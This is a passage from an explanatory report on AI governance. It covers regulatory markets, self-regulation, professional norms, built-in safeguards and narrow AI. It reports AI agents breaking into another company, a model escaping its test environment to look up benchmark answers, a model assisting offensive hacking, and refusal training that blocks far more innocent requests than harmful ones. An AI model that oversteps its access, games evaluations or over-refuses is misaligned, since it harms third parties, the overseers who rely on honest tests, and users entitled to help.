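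The government might not be able to judge a regulator by its results when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose the government wants the annual chance of a disaster to be below 1 in 10,000, and a lax regulator allows a chance of 1 in 100. After ten years there would still be about a 90% chance that no disaster had happened, in which case the lax regulator's record would look as good as a strict one's. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would take much of the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

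How the government pays the regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open*. They found that if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe developers, developers may learn to behave just well enough for the level of scrutiny they face, leaving regulators little reason to invest in better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model, and no country has yet tried the full scheme on frontier AI.

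Regulatory markets combine private regulation with AI-specific law, because the law requiring AI developers to hire a licensed regulator would be an AI-specific rule. Someone who supports private regulation because they distrust AI legislation would still need a legislature to pass that law.

### Speed and scope

Companies can make promises and decisions about their own models quickly, but shared institutions take longer to build. The September accord came less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI could shelve its own model as soon as it saw the test results. If the Standards Authority opens at the end of December 2026, more than five months will have passed since Hassabis proposed it. At METR's latest doubling rate, models' time horizons almost triple in that time. INPO was faster than most such institutions, but it still needed years to build the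 inspections and peer pressure that made it effective.

Self-regulation can cover activities that most laws don't. The accord applies to training as well as release, which in principle includes the kind of internal testing that led to the July hack. A standards body could also agree on a new test within weeks of learning about a danger, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

Self-regulation binds only the companies that agree to it. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not the accord, and no foreign developer signed the accord. A single company outside the rules can publish the weights of a dangerous model, and the other companies cannot undo the release by showing restraint. Self-regulation also does not compensate people who have been harmed. If AI companies behave like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they will do the most to prevent failures that damage their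 own business, such as an agent destroying a customer's files, and the least to prevent harm to third parties.

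## Norms set by researchers, professions and communities

Researchers, professions and users can also make rules for AI, sometimes against the wishes of AI companies. This bottom-up governance differs from industry self-regulation in who makes the rules and who can enforce them. Company executives signed the September accord, and their own boards are supposed to hold them to it. When scientists agree to avoid a dangerous experiment, other scientists enforce the agreement by refusing to publish, hire or work with anyone who ignores it.

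### Ostrom's villages

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. They had done this without private ownership or government control, though many economists had assumed that one or the other was necessary. Ostrom listed eight "design principles" that the lasting communities tended to share. Four of them are especially relevant to AI.

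| Principle | In the villages Ostrom described | In frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | In Törbel, Switzerland, an outsider who bought land got no right to the shared pasture | Few companies can train frontier models, but anyone can modify published weights |
| Mutual monitoring | Neighbours could count each other's cows | Companies train and test models in private |
| Graduated sanctions | In some Japanese villages, penalties ranged from a gift of sake to banishment | Critics can complain or resign, with little in between |
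| A voice for those affected | Törbel's cattle owners voted on the rules | AI affects billions of people, and companies consult few of them |

Membership is the condition that frontier AI development comes closest to meeting. There has been some monitoring: in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. But the tests required both companies' consent, and neither could watch the other train a model.

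A bigger difficulty is that AI developers can harm people who have no say in what they do. Ostrom deliberately chose cases that each involved 50 to 15,000 people, who could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. Villagers who overgraze their pasture, for example, go hungry themselves. AI developers could monitor and punish each other perfectly and still agree on rules that mainly suit themselves.

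### Wanting to comply

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to influence AI developers. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and funding conditions, constrain or reward developers whether or not they care about safety. Intrinsic measures make them want to build beneficial AI. For example, a respected colleague might make the case for it, or a research community might stigmatize careless work.

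Baum claims that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures succeed. Most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the police hardly ever enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because people would do it in protest.

The flag example is speculative, but Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect in an experiment described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, while four others did not. Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt they were paying for the service.

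However, the fine was small, and a severe penalty can work even on people who resent it. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the Commerce Department's directive in June 2026 but still withdrew both models within hours. Anyone could see whether those models were on sale, but it is much harder to see whether an engineer who tested a model for dangers really tried to find any. Baum's claim is most convincing for work like this, where a law can require a test but can't easily make anyone do it well.

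### Asilomar

The best-known norm scientists have set for themselves concerns recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, because colleagues feared the modified bacterium might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. Berg later recalled that laboratories around the world did so.

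In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while high-risk work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments.

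Legal risk as well as conscience motivated the scientists at Asilomar. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could face multimillion-dollar lawsuits if their work hurt anyone. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made them binding on the researchers it funded. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

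The meeting also had a narrow agenda, which left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans. The public had little say. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Nobody can tell how much the precautions helped, since the experiments may have been safer than Berg feared.

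AI researchers and others tried something similar in March 2023, when they called on laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause in their own work, and their field depended on public grants. Most signatories of the 2023 letter, by contrast, had no control over the companies' training runs, and no funder could withdraw the companies' money.

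### The arXiv cap

Researchers have more control over where they publish. Many post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards, and AI has made their job much harder. The archive received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests.

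On 1 October the archive limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improved its moderation. It received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

October's total was about 4% higher than September's, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years. The cap did not stop the growth but may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is not much evidence. The cap also doesn't affect people who submit one or two papers a month, however many there are. The day after the announcement, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns.

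The archive does well on several of Ostrom's principles. It knows who its submitters are, moderators check each paper, and the penalties vary: moderators can decline a paper, and in May 2026 the archive introduced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated material they haven't checked. But monitoring that works in a village may not work for 40,000 papers a month. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reported doubts that staff could enforce the ban at that scale.

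A simple cap on submissions is easier to enforce but treats good and bad papers alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. A productive researcher with three sound results now has to hold one back or find a co-author to submit it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Norms are harder to enforce against an employer. Many AI safety researchers believe they should be free to raise concerns and work openly with outside experts. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 tested how much that belief protects them.

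OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July hack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

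The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
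- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior colleagues supported this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). A company dealing with a security breach has good reason to worry about disappearing messages, although many people use them for ordinary privacy. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared and why it justified firing them.

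Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the penalty, so the researchers' norm protected them only as long as the company accepted it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their abrupt dismissal leaves their former colleagues unsure what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The request seems sensible even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because a company that wants its policies followed also benefits from making them clear.

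Nobody has measured whether the firings made other staff more reluctant to speak. A former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

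Employees have more power in large numbers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But management could still reverse that promise, and did so in February 2025, almost seven years later.

Legislation can offer longer-lasting protection. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to staff who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

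### Licensing engineers

A professional licence would give engineers more power to resist their employers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring one for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would have to complete standard training and follow binding technical and ethical standards that their profession wrote. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood, as doctors can.

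Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers built for hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients. Under her proposal, such errors would be malpractice. An engineer whose manager told her to skip a test could reply that she would lose her licence, and the company could not legally replace her with an unlicensed engineer.

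A profession can expel a member by itself, but it needs the state's help to stop that person from working. Licensing therefore turns a professional norm into a public rule. The duty to hold a licence would apply only to people who build AI, so it would be an AI-specific rule even if engineers wrote every standard.

Software engineers have shown little interest in voluntary licensing. The national body that sets US engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. A compulsory licence would create demand for the exam, but examiners would still need to know what to test. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature. That objection is stronger for frontier AI, where experts still disagree about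 how to show that a model is safe. A licensed profession might also limit entry to protect its members' pay, and many of the engineers writing its standards would own shares in the companies they were supposed to restrain.

### Asking the public

Engineers are a tiny share of the people AI affects. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's principles. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic was already training its models with a written "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training.

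The participants used a website called Polis to propose short statements about how the chatbot should behave and to vote on each other's statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers looked for statements with support across the groups. They removed duplicates, rewrote the remaining statements as instructions and trained a model on them. They also trained a comparison model on principles written by Anthropic.

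About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the publicly guided one showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, race and disability.

Ordinary people can evidently contribute to a model's principles without making the model less capable. But Anthropic decided whom to ask, helped turn their statements into instructions and chose what to do with the result. It later added a principle about disability from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants had no way to make Anthropic adopt the other principles or to check how closely any model followed them.

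### Speed and scope

Norms can take effect quickly when the people doing the work agree with them. Berg's pause needed only a letter, and the archive's cap applied on the day it was announced. More detailed rules take longer. Seven months passed between Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting, and another 16 before the NIH issued its guidelines.

Norms can also influence work that inspectors rarely see, such as how hard a researcher looks for flaws in a model before its release. They have much less effect on people outside the community. A criminal who downloads a model's weights doesn't need to publish papers, keep a licence or earn other researchers' respect.

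## Safeguards built into AI systems

A limit built into a model can affect people who ignore professional norms, because it comes with the model. Built-in safeguards can also be part of the infrastructure a model runs on, but they don't include defences elsewhere, such as repairing the software that hackers attack.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explained in *Code* (1999) how design can regulate people's behaviour, as law does. He described four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the way things are built. A law can forbid shops to sell cigarettes to children, and social norms discourage people from smoking in a friend's car. The price of cigarettes also affects smoking, as does their design, because smokeless cigarettes can be used in more places. On the internet the architecture is software, so programmers constrain users much as legislators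 do.

Design also works differently from law. A speed limit depends on drivers obeying it or police catching them, whereas a speed bump physically slows every vehicle, even an ambulance.

### Who wants the safeguard

Built-in safeguards are an alternative to AI-specific rules only when developers adopt them voluntarily or when customers or insurers insist on them. For example, a bank might refuse to buy an AI agent that can send payments without a person's approval, but a statute requiring that limit in all AI agents would be an AI-specific rule.

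Customers have demanded safeguards less than some people expected. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this prediction has not come true. The safeguards customers do demand are likely to protect customers more than anyone else. A bank, for example, has good reason to demand protection for its own money, but it loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital.

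### Removing dangerous training data

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text and code. To keep it from learning a dangerous skill, a developer can search the collection, usually with a smaller model that scores each document, and delete the dangerous material before training. This benefits potential victims, who will probably never know it, while the developer pays for the search and may end up with a model that has lost some useful abilities along with the dangerous one.

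Filtering dangerous material out of training data can work well for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several fairly small models without text related to biological weapons. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

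Hacking skill is harder to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage that rewarded the model for completing tasks successfully. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then published the model's weights on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

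Moonshot also published measurements of the removal's effect, which developers rarely do. It gave each model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and counted how many the model could turn into working attacks within three attempts. The scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
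|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut 9.5 points, or about a sixth, from the 57.2-point gain the new model would otherwise have made over its predecessor. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with ten such flaws could still expect to exploit about eight of them instead of nine. The test may understate the effect, because a model that already solves nearly every task can't score much higher even if it is much more capable. The removal might matter more on harder tasks.

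Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but it did not aim to make the model harmless. Maier reports that the company justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a limit rises whenever closed models improve, so Moonshot could respect it and still release a model that solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as its previous one.

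The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw in June. Five months later, anyone with enough computing power could download a model about as good at these tasks.

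No law is known to have required Moonshot's restraint, and the company could have published the stronger version. But it gave up little that most customers pay for, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of general coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot was also under pressure. Constantin notes that its previous model had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the launch, China had also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each of these mattered.

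Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that receive little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing a hospital's IT department which flaws in its software are urgent.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold an ability it has, whereas filtering the training data tries to stop the model from acquiring that ability. After the main training, the developer collects many harmful and innocent requests and has people or another model judge the model's answers. Further training makes the preferred answers more likely, so that the model explains how a vaccine works but declines to help someone make a virus more deadly. Developers that run models on their own servers usually add separate filters that check conversations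 and block some of them.

Refusals protect potential victims and spare the developer scandals and lawsuits, but much of the burden falls on innocent users. Suppose that one in 10,000 questions about a dangerous subject comes from a person who means harm, and that a model refuses 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the innocent ones. Out of a million questions, it would refuse 95 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones, or about 105 innocent questions for each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable for questions about nerve gas but far too high for questions about medicine. A developer whose model refuses too often will also lose customers to competitors.

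Developers also don't have to make their models refuse harmful requests. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, and the model helped without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was well behind the leading American models at these tasks, so its failure to refuse was less dangerous than it would be in a more capable successor.

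### Marking AI-made content

Developers can also mark what their systems produce so that people can tell where it came from. One way is to attach a digitally signed record to a file, showing which tool made it and how it was later edited. Adobe, Microsoft and others developed a shared standard for these records, called Content Credentials. The record is detailed, but it is stored alongside the picture or video, and many websites discard it when someone uploads the file.

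A watermark is part of the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method for text. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule divides the possible words into two groups, and the method makes words in one group slightly more likely to be picked. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the rule can check for the watermark by counting the favoured words.

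If the two groups are the same size, a 200-word passage by a person should contain about 100 favoured words. A passage with 140 would occur by chance far less than once in a million times, so it is almost certainly watermarked. But a person's 20-word message would reach the same proportion, 14 favoured words, by chance about 6% of the time. A teacher who relied on that evidence would accuse many innocent students. The method therefore works much better on essays than on short social media posts.

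Watermarking text affects users very little. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google tested a watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no drop in users' ratings. Watermarks help readers, teachers and people whom a fake might impersonate. The developer benefits much less, and it may lose customers who want to pass off the model's writing as their own. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it added a watermark and a competitor did not.

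Governments have begun to require marks on AI output through AI-specific rules. China has done so since September 2025, the EU's AI Act requires the marks to be machine-readable, and India added its labelling rule in early 2026. Even a perfect mark proves only that a participating tool made something. A picture without one could come from a camera or from an AI tool that adds no mark.

### Agents that obey the law

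Refusal training usually follows a list of forbidden subjects written by the developer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers should instead design agents to refuse actions that would be illegal under the laws that already apply to people. Ramakrishnan, a law professor, also argues for negligence liability.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them and break the law whenever it serves that person. A good henchman still avoids most crimes because getting caught would hurt its employer. If an official orders it to search his political opponents' tax records, it will weigh the chance of discovery, whereas a law-following agent would refuse even if nobody could ever find out. Human employees sometimes refuse such orders, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues worry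 most about agents in government. Officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, which works badly for a phrase such as "reasonable care". Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. An agent could look up the law that applies to its task, check whether it has changed and ask a lawyer in a hard case. O'Keefe and colleagues put the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law well ahead of niche rules. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they might let an agent take some legal risks, as people do.

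Existing law places no duties on AI agents themselves, so Ramakrishnan's and Weil's liability proposals compare an agent's conduct with a human's. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this comparison will become less apt as agents do things no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or handing work to copies of themselves. It prefers to give agents legal duties of their own but no rights.

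Even perfect obedience to the law might not be enough to make AI systems safe. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get round rules designed to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, which is hard to establish for a machine.

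Law-following agents disadvantage users who would have profited from breaking the law and benefit everyone those users would have harmed. That division is attractive, but it creates a commercial problem for developers, because some customers will pay for an agent that breaks the law for them. AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. But the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which would probably have been a crime if people had done it, suggests that developers cannot yet rely on their agents to obey it.

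O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents be designed to follow the law where the stakes are high, rather than rely on voluntary adoption. For instance, anyone deploying an agent in government would first have to show that it obeys the law. This duty would be specific to AI, although the laws the agents followed would mostly be general ones.

### Rules without a regulator

Supporters of built-in safeguards point out that these work without a regulator to enforce them. A model's refusal applies in every conversation, wherever the user lives, while an inspector has power in only one country. It can also prevent injuries that a court, which usually acts after the harm, could only compensate. Safeguards can be more precise than government orders. The June directive cut everyone off from Fable 5, including people who used it to write invoices, whereas the stronger safeguards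 that Anthropic later agreed to targeted hacking.

One developer's safeguards don't restrict another developer's models. Moonshot lowered K3.1 Pro's score on its test from 90.5% to 81%, but DeepSeek's open model solved 85.7% of the tasks, so an attacker who cared only about this ability would choose DeepSeek's model. The best score available from these two open models therefore fell by only 4.8 points. If DeepSeek's next model reaches 90%, almost none of that reduction will remain.

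This objection is strongest for people who plan their crimes and will look for the most useful model. But much harm is less deliberate. A teenager in despair will probably talk to whichever chatbot is already on his phone, and a company whose agent is about to delete its records didn't choose the agent to do that. In these cases, a safeguard in one popular product can prevent harm even if every competitor is careless.

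Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot make anyone install an improved safeguard, and other people can alter the model to remove its refusals. Filtering the training data should last longer, since it leaves less ability to uncover, but K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability despite the filtering.

Computing infrastructure can provide some protection where the model does not. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Many users will therefore have to rent computers from a cloud company, which could refuse customers it suspects of crime. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large computing systems. But a cloud company that inspected its customers' work closely enough to do this would also learn a great deal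 about the honest ones. A well-funded criminal group or a government could avoid the inspection by buying its own machines.

Lessig worried most about who writes the code, "and with what values". When a model refuses a request, the user usually can't appeal or find out exactly which rule applied. Unelected people at Moonshot decided how much hacking ability the public should be able to download. Designers also have commercial interests. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* criticises a few frontier developers for casting open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as the public's defence, a story that favours their products. AISI's results suggest that the story is partly true, even if it is self-serving.

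Law-following agents would partly address this worry, because legislatures would write most of the rules. Developers would still have to decide which laws count, how cautiously to interpret them, and what an agent should do in a country whose laws forbid criticism of the government.

### Speed and scope

A developer that runs its own model can make its refusals stricter within days and apply the change to every user at once. Filtering training data takes longer because it doesn't affect models already trained on the removed material. Marking AI-generated content becomes useful only when most popular tools do it and websites check for the marks, which has taken years and, increasingly, legislation.

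A safeguard built into an AI system applies in every country where people use the system, but it covers only what its designers thought to include. It protects other people as well as customers, which pledges and contracts often fail to do, but only against harm from the model it is built into. Developers can go further and restrict a system's purpose, so that it never acquires most dangerous abilities.

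## Building narrow AI instead of general AI

Several researchers want developers to build AI systems that do one job, or that leave all action to people, in place of general-purpose agents. They often call such systems "narrow AI" or "tools", but these words cover three different limits:

- Narrow training means that the developer trains the system for one task or domain, so it never learns much else.
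- Narrow permitted use means that the system can do many things, but its developer or owner allows only some of them.
- Lack of agency means that the system provides information and people decide what to do with it.

A system can have one of these limits without the others.

| | Narrow training | Narrow permitted use | Lack of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Yes | Yes, since it can do little else | Yes |
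| A self-driving car | Mostly | Yes | No |
| A general model sold only for coding | No | Yes | Often no |
| A general model that answers questions but takes no actions | No | No | Yes |

Strictly speaking, only AlphaFold and the self-driving car are narrow AI, and the car is only mostly narrow, because a narrow task sometimes requires broad training. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it can drive reliably enough to be safe.

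Some of these limits are easy to remove. If a company sells a general model only for coding, its contracts and filters impose the limit, and the model keeps its other abilities. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone writes a program that carries out its answers. Narrow training is harder to undo because the system has few other abilities.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

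Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early case for AI without agency. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue its own goals, and offered Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

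Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. Some people objected that programmers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He replied that security measures should stop them. His proposal therefore relied mainly on programmers' ordinary caution.

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to the whole AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating text or designing a machine part. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Individual services could still have broad knowledge. A translation service might benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but it would use that knowledge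 only to translate.

In this model, agents are one kind of product among many, and nobody needs an all-purpose one. Drexler thought the industry was already developing in this direction. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a 2019 workshop, he called the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It relies on developers' choices, which he expected them to make naturally. He also warned that AI services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

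Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to require by law what Karnofsky and Drexler left voluntary. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which for him includes limited agents and general models that stay under firm human control.

He proposes that governments cap the total computation that goes into any model at 10²⁷ calculations, and separately cap how fast it runs. The first cap is about 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations he estimates it took to train GPT-4. AlphaFold used roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Below the cap, developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, while developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability. Licensing would follow, and all of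 these measures would be AI-specific rules.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, for instance, the system might give a probability of 8%.

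Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the range of actions available to a system, and the pursuit of goals. They think a system needs all three to escape human control. A chatbot that can only reply to users has a small range of actions, but training on human feedback usually gives it goals. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

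Scientist AI was a research plan, not a finished system. Bengio and colleagues hope that researchers and companies will choose it, but they concede that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing that. They therefore also call for legislation and international treaties.

### How much narrow systems can deliver

The case for narrow AI depends on three claims: that narrow systems can provide most of the benefits of AI, that it is easier to test them and to hold someone responsible for them, and that developers can be led to prefer them.

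AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow systems can provide large benefits. It has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre argues that physicists and doctors with tools like AlphaFold could achieve almost everything people want from AI. He admits that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

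Later results suggest that building narrow AI instead of general AI would mean giving up more than he thought. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general models from Google and OpenAI solved five of six, working in ordinary language.

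In 2026 general models moved on to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Someone using Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains the result. In November three computer scientists published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That month METR also reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in software.

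The results in mathematics are a strong argument against training AI narrowly, since the same models also draft emails and plan holidays. They are a weaker argument against building AI without agency, because a proof or counterexample is an answer that people can check without letting the model do anything else. Long software tasks, however, require the model to run programs, read the errors and try again. General AI without agency could therefore still do much of the mathematics but would be unable to do a lot of the software work.

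### Testing and responsibility

The claim that narrow AI is easier to test is better supported. Aguirre notes that a chess program may make an unexpected move, but it won't do anything except play chess. Drexler adds that a stable product with one purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release. Wang, Selbst and colleagues reached a similar view when they compared task-specific with general-purpose AI. They also found that responsibility is easier to assign for a system with one job.

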